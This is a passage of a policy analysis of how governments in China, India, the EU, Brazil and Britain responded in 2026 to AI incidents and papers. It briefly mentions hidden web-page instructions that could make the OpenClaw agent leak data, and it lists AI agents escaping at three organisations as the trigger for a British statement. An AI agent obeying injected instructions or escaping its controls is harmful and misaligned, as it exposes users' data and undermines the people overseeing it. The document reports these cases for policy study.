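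In Beijing, the party's theory journal published a comment on its website within three days, and TC260 described a similar case in its September framework. Some of the shift in language came before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, since Xi had already spoken in Shanghai about "loss of control". DigiChina's *Forum* called this his first known public use of the phrase about AI specifically, though in January he had applied it to future technologies in general. One contributor doubted that China's leaders were worried about misaligned AI in the sense Western researchers mean.

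Twelve days before the disclosure, Indian officials had announced that they were drafting a law. The EU's power to fine developers of the largest models took effect on 2 August, twelve days after the disclosure, but legislators had set that date two years earlier. Brazil's Congress had already postponed its vote until after the elections. Of India, the EU, Brazil and China, only China produced a policy text that clearly took account of the incident, and that text is not binding.

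### An alarm inside China

China also had its own AI scare, which had little to do with American campaigners. OpenClaw, a free program that lets an AI agent carry out tasks on a user's computer, spread rapidly in China early in 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions carried high security risks. In mid-March the computer emergency centre described how hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a guide for users, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", whose title drew more than a million views on one social network.

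Concordia AI expects the episode to speed up standards for AI agents. Two were already in draft, and the scare gave officials a reason to want them sooner. Thirteen Chinese companies had also signed commitments on agent safety in early February, before most of the warnings.

### The statement on cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses before they announced them on 5 December, and kept the methods secret. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

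Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. On 6 December, India's Hindustan Times reported the delay of the consultation paper in the context of global concern about AI and encryption, but one day is too short to judge any government's policy.

A finance ministry could read about Mythos in a British institute's evaluation, but the secrecy around the cryptographic finding means that a government Washington has not briefed cannot check it. That government has to trust the companies, American or British officials, or its own mathematicians' guesses about which methods are weak. Chinese officials have the least reason to trust the companies or the American and British officials.

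### Papers, campaigns or incidents

The table shows some dated official responses and what each asked for.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Event before it | Main request or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February to late March | Warnings from three Chinese agencies | Spread of OpenClaw | Safer installation and use of agents |
| 27 April | Reserve Bank of India's advisory | Mythos, 7 April | Stronger defences at banks |
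| May | German regulator's new department | Mythos | Inspections of banks |
| 7 September | British minister's statement to parliament | Escapes by agents at three organisations | Money for biosecurity and incident response |
| 14 September | TC260's third framework | The July break-in | Voluntary guidance on AI risks |
| 6 December | Indian ministry's explanation of its late paper | Advances in AI models | More time |

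Most of these officials acted after an incident or a company's demonstration of a new ability. None of them asked developers to slow down. Papers and dialogues had less effect on when governments acted, but some effect on what they wrote, especially in China. The campaign for a slowdown is the least likely of the three to explain any entry in the table, because four of the six entries have clear causes in security or in earlier standards work.

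The comparison somewhat understates the experts' contribution. Mythos and the cryptographic weaknesses became public because researchers tested their own models and told people what they found. Without that work, and without evaluators to confirm it, regulators would have had no incident to respond to. Foreign officials also couldn't learn much from the July break-in until OpenAI disclosed and explained it.

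Without a serious incident, governments and experts tend to have different priorities. More than 1,500 organisations, governments and others submitted written comments before the UN dialogue in July 2026. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Incidents can make safety a higher priority for governments for a while.

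The response to an incident depends partly on which remedies are already available. Indian banks could strengthen their defences within weeks of Mythos because security specialists had spent years documenting how. Nobody could have given the central bank an equally detailed procedure for pausing a foreign training run. If advocates want the next incident to lead to more than better defences, they will need a tested proposal that a regulator can adopt in the first month, and someone the regulator already trusts to present it.
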